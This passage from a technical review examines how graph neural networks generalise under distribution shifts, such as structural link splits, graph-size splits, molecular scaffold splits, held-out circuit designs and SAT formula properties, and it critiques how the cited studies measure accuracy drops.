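The table leaves out the SP splits of ogbl-ppa. One has only 20 test links, and the paper lists the same GCN scores under the forward splits in one table and under the backward splits in another.

In the remaining 40 splits, RA had the highest score in 16, the plain GCN in 5, and one of the five specialised predictors in 19. RA came first in 12 of the 16 ogbl-collab splits, while specialised predictors came first in 11 of the 12 ogbl-ppa splits. Some averages for ogbl-ddi are very noisy. In one backward PA split, for example, NCNC averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 15.2.

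RA may also have had an unfair advantage in the forward CN splits. On the (0, 1, 2) split of ogbl-collab, ranking pairs by their number of common neighbours gave an MRR of 1%, which fits a graph in which those neighbours are missing. RA also needs common neighbours but scored 32% on the same split, presumably because it had access to more of the graph.

Backward splits based on CN and SP were usually harder than forward ones. A lack of training data can't explain this on ogbl-collab, where the backward (2, 1, 0) split has about 1.7 million training links, compared with 58,000 in the forward (0, 1, 2) split. For PA, the backward splits were often easier, and NCNC and LPFormer did better on them than on the forward splits in all three networks.

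Several of the backward CN scores are below the 2.4% that guessing would give, which means that the models ranked real links below most non-links. HeaRT makes this likely because it picks non-links partly for having many common neighbours, while the test links in the (2, 1, 0) split have none. A model that has learned to treat common neighbours as evidence for a link therefore ranks those non-links above the real links. Relaxing the thresholds so that the test set includes links with one or two common neighbours raised RA's score on ogbl-collab from 0.6 to 15.9. The backward CN results therefore reflect both the shift and the way HeaRT chooses non-links.

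### What the losses compare

Revolinsky and colleagues summarise their results as percentage changes from each model's score on the original HeaRT benchmark. On ogbl-ppa and ogbl-ddi, nearly every model lost more than half of its score. On ogbl-collab the changes were mixed, and LPFormer appears to have gained 117.5% on the forward PA splits.

The baselines for ogbl-collab are doubtful, however. The reported percentages imply original scores of about 18.3 for GCN and 28.1 for RA, but only 7.6 for LPFormer. The best model compared on ogbl-collab under HeaRT in *TGSBM* scored 7.77, which is close to LPFormer's baseline but far below the other two. With a baseline near 7, GCN's average of 17.2 on the forward CN splits would be a large gain instead of the reported loss of 5.7%. A smaller error is that the summary gives GCN a loss of 7.7% on the backward SP splits, when the loss calculated from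 its raw scores is about 77%.

Even with sound baselines, these changes would be differences between two separately trained models, so they would not strictly be accuracy drops. The original benchmark trains its model on different links and tests it against different non-links. LPShift does not hold back any links that resemble its training links, so it has no in-distribution (ID) test for the same trained model.

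### Remedies

Three of the remedies change the graph. DropEdge deletes random links during training. Edge proposal sets use one model to add likely links before a second model scores the pairs. A third method reweights the existing links. Revolinsky and colleagues tried all three on BUDDY, a specialised predictor that summarises the subgraph around each pair.

DropEdge had little effect except on the backward PA splits of ogbl-ddi, where it added 3.9 points, mostly from one of the three splits. Edge proposals and reweighting lowered the average on forward CN splits by 0.9 to 4.3 points in all three networks. On backward CN splits, edge proposals added 1.1 to 1.4 points. With that gain, BUDDY averaged 5.6 on ogbl-collab, no better than the GCN without any remedy.

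Three invariance methods (IRM, group DRO and VREx) and two domain alignment methods (DANN and CORAL) were tested on the GCN. On the forward CN splits of ogbl-collab, IRM cut the average from 17.2 to 6.6 and group DRO cut it to 5.3, while the other three methods changed it by less than a point. None of the five seems likely to help on the (0, 1, 2) split, because every training link there has the same CN score, so the links can't be grouped by it. The largest gains came on backward splits. DANN and CORAL raised the GCN's score from 4.3 to 7.6 on the backward SP splits of ogbl-collab, and all five methods raised it from 1.2 to about 4 on the backward CN splits of ogbl-ddi.

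The same researchers have since tried generating new training examples with a method called FLEX, which Revolinsky, Shomer and Tang (2025) introduce in *Subgraph Generation for Generalizing on Out-of-Distribution Links*, later retitled *Subgraph Fusion for Generalizing to Out-of-Distribution Links*. A generator takes the subgraph around a training pair, keeps the node features and produces a different pattern of links. The predictor then trains on these altered subgraphs, while a penalty keeps the generator from drifting too far from realistic ones. They test FLEX on LPShift splits of five networks and on the original split of ogbl-collab, measuring the share of links that rank near the top.

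FLEX improved the GCN in 26 of 27 tests, by an average of 5%. It improved NCN, the model that NCNC extends, in all 27, by an average of 28%. The median gain for NCN was 4.6%, and a few tests with very low starting scores raised the average. On the forward CN split of ogbl-ppa, NCN went from 1.6% to 4.0%, a relative gain of 144%. On the original split of ogbl-collab, where the shift comes from time rather than a threshold, the GCN rose from 50.4% to 52.4% and NCN from 64.8% to 65.0%. IRM and group DRO again did worse than ordinary training.

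Other recent work tries to build link predictors that generalise to entirely new graphs. In *Universal Link Predictor by In-Context Learning on Graphs*, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a model example links from an unseen graph and report that it can match or beat models tuned for that graph. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* holds out a random quarter of the entities in a knowledge graph for its link test. Neither design isolates the structure around a pair of nodes, because many properties can change together in a new graph and a random choice of entities does not target any of them.

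### A shift in representations and a loss of accuracy

Revolinsky and colleagues also prove that splitting links by a structural score changes the distribution of the representations a model computes for them. Suppose the number of common neighbours can be recovered from a model's vector for a pair. If training links have no common neighbours and test links have at least two, no vector can occur in both sets. If the model does not use the score, the distribution need not change. In the ring, for example, a plain GNN gives every pair the same representation.

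A change in representations does not necessarily reduce accuracy, though. Suppose the training links have one or two common neighbours, the non-links have none, and the model has learned that more common neighbours make a link more likely. Test links with five common neighbours are then outside the training range but easier to classify.

The experiments with edge proposals, however, show that matching the distribution of the score is not enough to restore performance. On the two forward SP splits of ogbl-collab, adding the proposed links reduced the distance between the training and test distributions of SP scores from 5.93 to 0.012 on one split and from 5.35 to 0.003 on the other. Yet BUDDY's MRR also fell, from 16.2 to 7.4 and from 16.4 to 9.6. The added links may have changed the meaning of the score, since a path through a wrongly proposed link is poor evidence that two researchers will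 work together. On the backward PA splits of ogbl-ddi, by contrast, the distance and the errors both fell.

The same caution applies to the claim that backward splits can resemble natural shifts. In the original split of ogbl-collab, training and test links differ in their number of common neighbours. Revolinsky and colleagues used a statistical test to compare this split with splits of a generated graph. They found no difference between the generated graph's training and test links under a random split, but a clear difference, with a p-value of 0, under a backward CN split, as they had for the original ogbl-collab. With tens of thousands of links, however, even a small difference gives a p-value near 0, so the test does not establish that the two shifts are similar in size.

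## Splitting collections of real graphs by size, scaffold and design

When a dataset is a collection of separate graphs, such as molecules, a split can keep whole graphs out of training, so no link connects a training node to a test node. If the theory of d-patterns is right, a split by size should reduce accuracy less on molecules than on social networks, where hubs have more links in larger networks.

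### From small graphs to large ones

In 2021, Yehudai and colleagues split seven two-class graph collections by size. NCI1 and NCI109 contain small molecules, Proteins and DD contain proteins, and Deezer, Twitch and IMDB-Binary contain social networks. They trained a three-layer GNN on the smallest half of each collection and tested it on the largest tenth. In NCI1, the small graphs have 20 nodes on average and the large ones have 61. They measured ID accuracy on a random tenth of the small graphs, which they kept out of training.

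They also measured how much local structure differed between the small and large graphs, using the 20 most common 2-patterns in each group. The distance between the groups is 0 if the patterns occur in the same proportions in both and 1 if the groups have no patterns in common. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common class among the large graphs.

| Collection | Pattern distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Drop | Large graphs, after pretraining | Large graphs, constant guess |
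|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1 | 56.5% | 41.1% | 15.4 | 44.0% | 65.0% |
| Twitch | 1 | 69.7% | 60.5% | 9.2 | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| IMDB-Binary | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% | 7.3 | 61.9% | 55.6% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% | -0.6 | 84.7% | 90.2% |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% | 9.6 | 67.8% | 80.8% |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 9.5 | 74.8% | 78.6% |
| DD | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% | -5.2 | 74.9% | 79.7% |
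| Average | – | 70.0% | 63.5% | 6.5 | 67.5% | 72.6% |

Pattern distance predicts these drops poorly. All three social collections lost accuracy, but NCI1 and NCI109, the two collections of small molecules, lost slightly more than Twitch even though their small and large graphs have very similar patterns. This contradicts the prediction about molecules. Proteins lost no accuracy at a distance of 0.48. Across the seven collections, the correlation between distance and drop is about 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few points.

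The distance is a rough measure because it leaves out rarer patterns and because a three-layer network responds to 3-patterns. A more serious problem is that the mix of classes changes with size. Class A makes up 62% of the small graphs in NCI1 but only 19% of the large ones. Suppose a network labels 85% of class A and 60% of class B correctly at every size. Its accuracy would be 75.6% on the small graphs and 64.8% on the large ones. These figures are almost the same as the real results, even though the network is no worse at recognising either class in large graphs.

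The Deezer result, the largest drop in the table, has a similar weakness because the network had hardly learned the task. It scored 56.5% on the small graphs, where always guessing the more common class would score 55.2%. The same guess would score 35.0% on the large graphs, a drop of 20 points.

For Proteins and DD, the change in class proportions may have hidden a loss in performance. About 90% of the large graphs in Proteins belong to one class, so always guessing that class would beat the network's accuracy of 76.0%. A network might also have learned from the small graphs that bigger proteins tend to belong to that class, which would help it on the large ones. These seven drops are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that a difference in patterns predicts failure.

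### Pretraining on local patterns

If unfamiliar patterns cause the failures, training on the patterns of large graphs should help even without labels. Yehudai and colleagues designed a pretraining task for this purpose. For each node, they build a tree with that node at the root, its neighbours in the next layer, their neighbours in the one after, and so on. The network learns to predict how many nodes with each feature appear in each layer.

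In the six-node graph (the triangle A-B-C with the tail C-D-E-F), the tree for node D has layers of 1, 2, 5 and 9 nodes. A node can appear several times because the tree also goes back along links already used. The tree for node A has layers of 1, 2, 5 and 11 nodes, so the two nodes differ only in the third layer below the root, just as they first differ in their 3-patterns.

The network first learns this task on both small and large graphs. Yehudai and colleagues then freeze its message-passing layers and train only the final classifier on the labelled small graphs. Zhang and colleagues would class this as adaptation, because the method uses data from the test distribution.

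Pretraining raised average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%. The gain averaged 5.4 points on the four collections with the largest pattern distances and 2.1 points on the other three. These gains fit the theory better than the drops do, but the standard deviations between runs were 3 to 12 points, and NCI109 gained 5.9 points despite a distance of only 0.16.

Training on large unlabelled graphs was not enough by itself. Four other pretraining tasks, including reconstructing hidden node features, lowered the average to between 57% and 61%. Learning the tree task and the classification task together gave 63.6%, almost no gain. A few labelled large graphs also helped, and with ten of them ordinary training did about as well as pretraining. On eight tasks from a larger collection of molecules, ordinary training averaged 71.9% and pretraining 70.9%. Yehudai and colleagues call that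 test inconclusive because they had to discard the atom and bond features.

### Size splits with the same mix of classes

In *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, Li, Koutra and Yan (2023) also trained on graphs from the smallest half of each collection. They avoided the earlier problem with the classes by taking the largest graphs of each class separately for the large test set, which gave it the same mix of classes as the small test set. The large test graphs were 2 to 10 times the size of the small ones.

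Their five collections include BBBP, for predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, and BACE, for predicting whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. Scores are F1 percentages, which are high only if a model finds most positive cases and raises few false alarms. Each cell gives the score on small graphs, then on large ones.

| Collection | GCN | GIN | Network without message passing |
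|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 91.4 → 68.6 | 88.3 → 66.7 | 90.4 → 55.6 |
| BACE | 63.7 → 28.7 | 57.0 → 23.0 | 61.1 → 21.1 |
| Proteins | 72.4 → 40.6 | 74.6 → 50.2 | 36.2 → 21.6 |
| NCI1 | 54.9 → 28.8 | 62.2 → 44.3 | 36.4 → 3.4 |
| NCI109 | 60.8 → 30.5 | 62.4 → 33.2 | 35.9 → 4.7 |

Every score fell, including on Proteins, where the GCN lost 32 points and GIN lost 24. The earlier result for Proteins probably depended on the change in classes, although the two studies also differ in their readouts and in how they measure performance.

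The network without message passing does not use links, yet its performance on BBBP fell more than the GCN's. Unfamiliar link patterns cannot explain that drop, so the node features or the readout must contribute to it.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the graphs' spectra, the eigenvalues of the matrix of links in the normalised form that a GCN uses for its weighted sums. The spectra of two graphs of different sizes were 2.6 to 3.1 times as far apart as those of two graphs of similar size. Part of the difference came from cycles, which tend to be longer in large graphs. When the researchers added nodes to the cycles of small graphs to match the lengths in large ones, the ratio fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, so most of the difference remained.

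They also criticise d-patterns for missing such changes, but a standard GNN misses them too, so a change in cycle length alone cannot change the node vectors it computes. It can harm predictions if the label depends on cycles and the network predicts those cycles from a local pattern that occurs with different cycles in large graphs than in small ones, as GIN may have done when it counted triangles.

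Adding information about cycles gave results consistent with this. Li and colleagues gave the GCN the average length of the cycles through each node, which it used to weight the nodes. The average performance gap between small and large graphs shrank from 29 points to 22. The weighting did not help without the cycle information.

### How a scaffold split works

A molecule's scaffold is usually defined, following Bemis and Murcko, as its rings and the chains that connect them, without the side chains. Aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen all have the same scaffold, a single benzene ring. If the six-node graph were a molecule, its scaffold would be the triangle.

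Molecules with the same scaffold often have similar properties. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) points out that a random split can put close variants of a training molecule in the test set. A scaffold split prevents this by putting all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes a common procedure, which sorts the scaffold groups from largest to smallest and uses them to fill the training, validation and test sets in that order. Nothing in the procedure is random, so everyone who uses it on a dataset gets the same split.

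It also puts the most common scaffolds in the training set and leaves rare ones for the test set. The test molecules can therefore be unusual in other ways, and some might be hard to classify even after training on similar molecules.

### Scaffold splits compared with random splits

Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Label Alignment*, compared the official scaffold splits of six molecular datasets with random splits whose training and test sets were the same sizes, so the amount of training data can't explain any difference in performance. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive molecule higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

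They trained a GCN and two kinds of simple classifier. One kind received only summary statistics about the links, such as size, density and clustering, and the other only the average of the atoms' features. Each cell gives the result in percent on the random split, then on the scaffold split.

| Dataset | GCN | Link statistics only | Atom features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 93 → 65 | 80 → 60 | 83 → 64 |
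| ClinTox | 75 → 61 | 62 → 53 | 71 → 58 |
| MolHIV | 69 → 62 | 71 → 70 | 67 → 64 |
| SIDER | 61 → 57 | 62 → 58 | 64 → 56 |
| BACE | 81 → 78 | 79 → 75 | 73 → 73 |
| Tox21 | 72 → 76 | 79 → 74 | 80 → 80 |

The GCN did worse on the scaffold split in five of the six datasets. The average drop across all six was 8.7 points, but only 4.8 without BBBP. Akula and colleagues ran the GCN once on each split, without tuning, and the smaller datasets have only 143 to 204 test molecules. Differences of 3 or 4 points on these datasets could be noise, but the 28-point drop on BBBP could not be.

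The simple classifiers also lost about 20 points on BBBP, so much of the difficulty there is not specific to GNNs. Either the test molecules are harder, or simple properties relate to the label differently for rare scaffolds.

The GRL-Safety benchmark tested ten methods on BACE and Tox21 with five runs each. All ten did worse on the scaffold split, losing 9.7 to 23.6 points on BACE and 5.4 to 7.5 on Tox21.

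A small drop in score was not always a good sign. On BACE, the GCN fell from 64.5% to 52.1%, while BGRL, a method that pretrains on unlabelled graphs, fell from 85.3% to 61.7%. BGRL lost almost twice as many points but still scored well above the GCN. The GCN could lose only 14.5 points before reaching the level of guessing, and it lost most of them.

The two studies disagree about the GCN. On BACE's scaffold split, it scored 78% in Akula and colleagues' test and 52% in GRL-Safety. On Tox21, the scaffold split raised its score in Akula and colleagues' test but lowered it by 5.9 points in GRL-Safety. GRL-Safety feeds its models text embeddings of atom descriptions, whereas Akula and colleagues used standard atom features and only the first of Tox21's twelve tasks. Any of these choices might explain the disagreement. The drop in score measured on a scaffold split therefore depends on more than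 the dataset and the architecture.

### Stricter splits for molecules

Two different scaffolds can be nearly identical. Benzene and pyridine, for instance, are both six-atom rings and differ only in that pyridine has a nitrogen atom in place of one carbon. A scaffold split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

*Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) compares scaffold splits with two alternatives. The maxmin split selects test molecules one at a time so that the small substructures they contain differ as much as possible from those in the other molecules. The time split puts older compounds in the training set and newer ones in the test set.

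Twenty-one models were tested on several toxicity datasets and scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The table includes KPGT, which is pretrained using known chemical descriptors, and GeoDILI, which uses bond angles.

| Split | Average of 21 models | GCN | KPGT | GeoDILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.4 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 40.1 |
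| Scaffold | 33.6 | 33.8 | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| Maxmin | 30.8 | 31.7 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| Time | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.3 | 37.4 |

The scaffold split reduced the average by 4.8 points, less than half the 10.7 points lost under the time split. Suárez-Barro and colleagues suggest that the scaffold split is too easy because similar molecules fall on both sides of it. In their benchmark, they also rotated the scaffold groups through five test sets, so they tested common scaffolds as well as rare ones, which may have made the split even easier.

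Maxmin picks out unusual molecules, which could be harder to classify regardless of the training data. Under a time split, the kinds of compounds chemists choose to test may change along with their structure. The best model also depended on the split. KPGT was clearly first under maxmin, but GeoDILI scored highest under the time split, where the uncertainty ranges of the leading models overlapped.

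### Holding out one circuit design

Circuits are another kind of graph where new designs matter in practice. *CTS-Bench* (Khadka, Roxy and Ahmed, 2026) covers the stage of chip design that builds the network that distributes the clock signal. Its models take a graph of a circuit's components and predict power use, wire length and clock skew, which is the difference in the signal's arrival time between parts of the chip.

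Khadka and colleagues' dataset covers five circuit designs. They arranged the designs' components in 486 ways and built ten clock networks for each arrangement. They trained on a processor, two cryptographic circuits and a network controller, and held out the fifth design, Zipdiv.

Models using the full graphs reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.90 on the designs used in training, but between 0 and 0.2 on Zipdiv. Khadka and colleagues also tried smaller graphs that merge groups of components, which cut memory use by a factor of 17. With these graphs, $R^2$ on Zipdiv was negative, which means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

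The comparison probably exaggerates the loss. For the familiar designs, Khadka and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the data. If they divided individual clock networks rather than arrangements, almost every test graph also appeared in training with a different clock network. $R^2$ also depends on how much the correct answers vary:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the correct answers}}$$

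The target values probably vary more across four designs than within one. If their variance on Zipdiv were a ninth of their variance on the other four designs, the same errors that give an $R^2$ of 0.90 on those four would give 0.10 on Zipdiv.

Still, the result shows that good accuracy on four designs does not guarantee useful predictions for a fifth. It cannot establish how often such failures happen, because the 500 Zipdiv examples are all versions of one circuit. The cause is also unclear. Khadka and colleagues chose Zipdiv because it is much smaller than the other designs and has a different structure, so either difference could have contributed to the failure. They suggest that the training designs may also have been too few and too similar. Holding out each of the five designs in turn would give five results instead of one and show whether Zipdiv is unusually difficult.

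## Logic problems and graph algorithms with known answers

When an exact procedure computes the label, as with shortest-path length, the correct rule is the same for every graph, so a changed rule cannot explain a fall in accuracy. The mix of answers may differ between the training and test graphs, for instance, or the test graphs may be harder to solve. The network may also have learned a shortcut, especially if it cannot express the correct rule.

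### A formula as a graph

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. For example, this formula holds exactly when $a$ and $b$ have different values:

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b)$$

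GNNs for SAT usually work on a graph with one node for each literal and one for each clause. Each literal is linked to its negation and to the clauses that contain it. The example becomes a ring of six nodes: $a$, clause 1, $b$, $\lnot b$, clause 2, $\lnot a$, and back to $a$.

Message passing can fail on longer formulas of this kind. Suppose six variables form a ring, and two clauses like those above force each variable to differ from the next. Alternating true and false satisfies the formula. If the same number of clauses instead links the variables into two separate triangles, the formula is unsatisfiable, because three variables cannot all differ when there are only two values. Yet in both graphs every literal has two clauses and its negation as neighbours, and every clause has two literals. All the d-patterns match, so a standard GNN gives both formulas the same answer. It therefore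 cannot compute satisfiability for every formula, and has to rely partly on patterns that only correlate with satisfiability.

### How StructureSAT divides formulas

Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, introduced StructureSAT to study which properties of a formula affect generalisation. It has 11 domains in four categories:

- The random formulas are random 3-SAT, where every clause has three literals, and SR, which consists of pairs that differ in one literal, with one satisfiable formula and one unsatisfiable formula in each pair.
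- The crafted formulas encode five graph problems: colouring, cliques, dominating sets, vertex covers and automorphisms.
- The pseudo-industrial formulas come from two generators, CA and PS, that imitate the communities and popular variables of industrial formulas.
- The industrial category contains formulas from a 2007 SAT competition and imitations from a generative model called G2SAT.

Fu and colleagues measure eight quantities on each formula's graph and cut every domain at the average value of each one. This gives 16 training groups per domain, each with 80,000 formulas for training and 10,000 for validation. Their main results cover six of the quantities:

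- Fractal dimension is the number $D$ for which the number of boxes of size $s$ needed to cover the graph falls roughly as $s^{-D}$.
- Modularity is high if many more links fall within communities than one would expect in a random graph with the same degrees.
- Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2.
- Entropy measures how evenly the links are spread over the nodes.
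- Two exponents describe how unevenly variables appear in clauses and how unevenly clauses vary in size.

StructureSAT uses the same test sets for models trained on the low half and models trained on the high half, whereas the splits in earlier sections use one half for training and the other for testing. Its results therefore compare two training sets and do not measure an accuracy drop for the property that defines the split.

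### Larger formulas

The main model is NeuroSAT, a network that passes messages between literals and clauses, here for 32 rounds. Fu and colleagues trained it on SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies, the first after training on the low half and the second after training on the high half. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | 10–40 variables | 40–100 variables | 100–200 variables |
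|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal dimension | 94.5 / 95.4 | 68.5 / 72.4 | 57.0 / 57.0 |
| Variable exponent | 94.4 / 93.1 | 69.7 / 67.1 | 56.8 / 54.5 |
| Clause exponent | 95.4 / 95.3 | 70.8 / 73.2 | 57.7 / 59.0 |
| Treewidth | 95.0 / 95.3 | 65.5 / 72.1 | 54.7 / 56.5 |
| Modularity | 93.8 / 94.8 | 70.8 / 73.3 | 57.9 / 57.8 |
| Entropy | 94.0 / 95.8 | 64.8 / 73.8 | 53.8 / 58.0 |

Formula size has a much larger effect than the choice of training half. Every version scores at least 93% on formulas of the training size and no more than 59% on the largest ones. The gap between halves is largest for entropy, at 9 points on formulas with 40 to 100 variables.

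High-entropy formulas may simply be larger, however. In its standard form, the entropy of a graph with $m$ links is

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{d_i}{2m}\log_2\frac{d_i}{2m}$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. If all $n$ nodes have the same degree, this equals $\log_2 n$, so a ring of six nodes has an entropy of 2.58 and a ring of twelve has 3.58. The industrial formulas, which are generally much larger, have an average entropy of 12.5, compared with 5.0 for SR. Fu and colleagues also find that entropy and treewidth rise together in SR, and treewidth has the next largest gap in the table.

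The paper states that more clauses always mean lower entropy. It also states that random 3-SAT formulas with more variables have higher values of almost all the properties tested there, and entropy was one of those tested. At a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, formulas with more variables also have more clauses, so the two statements conflict unless entropy is an exception to the second.

If the high-entropy half does contain larger formulas, its advantage may only mean that training on formulas with 35 variables prepares a network for formulas with 50 variables better than training on 15 does. The same problem affects the results for random 3-SAT, where high-entropy training raised accuracy on 40 to 100 variables from 72.0% to 81.7%, and high-modularity training raised it from 66.3% to 81.4%. To isolate either property, researchers would have to compare training formulas with the same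 numbers of variables and clauses.

### Easy and hard formulas of the same kind

Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable, and those with many are nearly always unsatisfiable. The formulas in between are hardest for ordinary solvers. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT in this hard region, at about 4.7 clauses per variable, and tested it at five clause-to-variable ratios.

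| Clauses per variable | 3.5 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

Accuracy is higher at every unfamiliar ratio than at the familiar one. Fu and colleagues describe each test set as 10,000 pairs, and their pairs elsewhere are half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable. If the same is true here, always giving one answer would score 50% at every ratio, so it could not explain the rise. With the natural mix of classes it could, because a network could score well at a ratio of 6 by always answering "unsatisfiable".

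Balancing the classes can still make the test easier. Satisfiable formulas are rare at a ratio of 6, and most of them have few variables because the transition between the classes is less sharp in small formulas. Unless the generator matched sizes within pairs, test sets far from the transition would contain more small formulas.

Another test varied the size of the backbone, the set of literals that are true in every satisfying assignment. All the formulas were satisfiable and had 100 variables and 403 clauses. NeuroSAT classified 97.1% of the formulas with a backbone of 10 as satisfiable, but only 42.6% of those with a backbone of 90. For a GCN, the share fell from 91.0% to 35.7%. A large backbone leaves few ways to satisfy a formula, so these formulas probably resemble unsatisfiable ones. Since the test has no unsatisfiable formulas, it cannot show whether the models became worse at separating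 the classes or more likely to predict "unsatisfiable" in general.

### Formulas from other domains

Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT, GIN and a GCN on SR and tested them on the other domains. Low-entropy training now gave the better average for all three, by 2.3 points for NeuroSAT, 4.1 for GIN and 6.7 for the GCN. The spread between runs reached 4.4 points, so only the GCN's difference is clear.

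Fu and colleagues suggest that a model generalises better to domains whose structure resembles its training data. The entropy results do not fit this explanation, because nearly all the other domains have higher average entropy than SR, yet training on the low-entropy half worked better.

Their results for GIN on ten separate domains allow a rough check of two other properties, fractal dimension and modularity. If similarity helps, training on the high half should work better when a domain's average is above SR's, and training on the low half should work better when it is below. This prediction holds in seven of the ten domains for fractal dimension and six for modularity, while random guessing would average five. The industrial results are also very noisy, since the test has only 12 formulas and each one changes the accuracy by 8 points.

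The domain affects accuracy far more than the choice of training half does. GIN scored 87% to 95% on random 3-SAT and PS whichever half it was trained on, but only 47% to 66% on the formulas that encode graph problems. Splitting SR at an average value keeps all the training formulas within one narrow family, which may be why the choice of half has so little effect on these domains.

### Clauses that may reveal the answer

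A SAT solver learns new clauses as it searches. These clauses follow from the original formula, so adding them never changes whether it is satisfiable. Fu and colleagues added such clauses to the SR formulas, about 16 for every 100 original clauses, and trained NeuroSAT on the expanded formulas.

| Test domain | With learned clauses | Original formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 99.9% | 50.0% |
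| PS | 99.6% | 51.1% |
| Colouring | 94.4% | 57.4% |
| CA | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Cliques | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The rule for the correct answer is the same in both columns, so the network clearly learned something other than that rule. Fu and colleagues point to fractal dimension, which is 3.4 for the original formulas and 2.5 for the augmented ones, while the other measured properties barely change.

A more direct explanation is that the learned clauses reveal the answer. When a solver proves a formula unsatisfiable, its last learned clauses can directly contradict each other, for example when one requires a variable to be true and another requires it to be false. A network that detects such contradictions would do very well with the added clauses. Without them, it would tend to classify every formula as satisfiable, which gives exactly 50% accuracy. Removing only the last few learned clauses from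 each formula would help test this explanation.

### Shortest paths learned from chains

Wittig and colleagues proved that a GNN that takes minima can learn shortest paths from a few chains if training reaches a low loss. To check whether training does reach a low loss, they trained two-layer networks on small sets of chains to carry out two rounds of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, then tested them on random, complete, star-shaped and other graphs with up to 1,024 nodes.

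The error, divided by the correct distance plus one, averaged 0.0032 on graphs with 64 nodes and 0.0033 on graphs with 1,024. On the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, it was about 0.008. The theorem assumes that each message is a single number, but messages in the first layer of the trained models had 16 components. Training can therefore find good solutions even when the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

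Two rounds find routes of at most two links, and nodes out of reach keep a placeholder value of 1,000. In a random graph with 1,024 nodes and an average degree of 6.4, fewer than 5% of the nodes are within two links of the source. A low average error on such a graph mostly means that the network preserved the placeholder. The denser random graphs are a better test because at 1,024 nodes almost every node is within reach, and the error on them was still only 0.0038.

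The network failed when Wittig and colleagues removed the mark on the source. The error on the mixed test set rose to about 0.84. The training loss was also much higher, so the network could not fit even the training chains.

It also failed when two layers had to predict three rounds. This time the error fell as the graphs grew, from 1.54 at 64 nodes to 0.57 at 1,024, probably because two links already reach most nodes in the larger dense graphs, so a third round changes few answers. A reader who looked only at graph size would wrongly conclude that the network improves on larger graphs.

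### Spanning trees with four times as many nodes

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the nodes of a graph at the lowest total weight. When all weights are different, the tree leaves out a link exactly when that link is the heaviest on some cycle. If the links A-B, B-C and A-C in the six-node graph weigh 1, 2 and 3, the tree leaves out A-C. It includes every link in the tail, because none of them is on a cycle.

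Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025) used this problem to test size generalisation in *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice*. Their graph transformer uses attention between all parts of the graph instead of message passing alone. Dong and Qin (2026) reproduced it in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, training it on a million graphs of 16 nodes and testing it on graphs of 64 nodes. They were mainly interested in edits that do or do not change the correct tree, but they also give detailed results by size.

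On the 64-node graphs, the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for links inside and outside the tree, was between 0.962 and 0.967. But each graph has about 198 links, and one mistake can make the whole tree wrong. In three training runs, the model got 15.2%, 13.7% and 7.9% of 10,000 graphs entirely right, compared with about 98% at 16 nodes.

Larger graphs have more links to get wrong, but this explains only a small part of the fall. A 64-node graph has eight times as many links as a 16-node graph. If mistakes were independent and equally common per link at both sizes, about $0.98^8$, or 85%, of the larger graphs would be entirely correct, but only 8% to 15% were.

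Dong and Qin also trained the same architecture on 64-node graphs, and it solved 9,155 of 10,000. The larger graphs are therefore only slightly harder for a model trained on them, and most of the drop in accuracy comes from the distribution shift. Many splits of real data lack this comparison.

The shift changes the graphs' structure as well as their size. The average degree doubles from about 3 to 6, and the share of links that belong to the tree falls from about 60% to 32%. A network trained on the higher share might select too many links. Forcing the predictions to form a tree would correct this, and in one run it raised the macro-F1 from 0.963 to 0.982.

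A message-passing network with the same number of layers lost even more accuracy, solving 9,110 of 10,000 graphs with 16 nodes but only 183 with 64.

*GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark covering many graph tasks, found a different trend for the same problem. Results for minimum spanning trees and the related Steiner trees improved on larger graphs, while those for topological sorting, maximum matching and maximum clique got worse. Without matched degrees and class proportions, it is hard to say whether such differences come from the algorithms or from the graphs.

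### Running the same layer more times

A network with a fixed number of layers cannot use information from further away, however well it trains. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, calculate the unavoidable error in a simple case. Each node on a large ring has an independent random number, and the target at a node is the sum of the numbers within $r$ links, scaled to have variance 1. A network with $k < r$ layers has a mean squared error of at least

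$$1 - \frac{2k+1}{2r+1}$$

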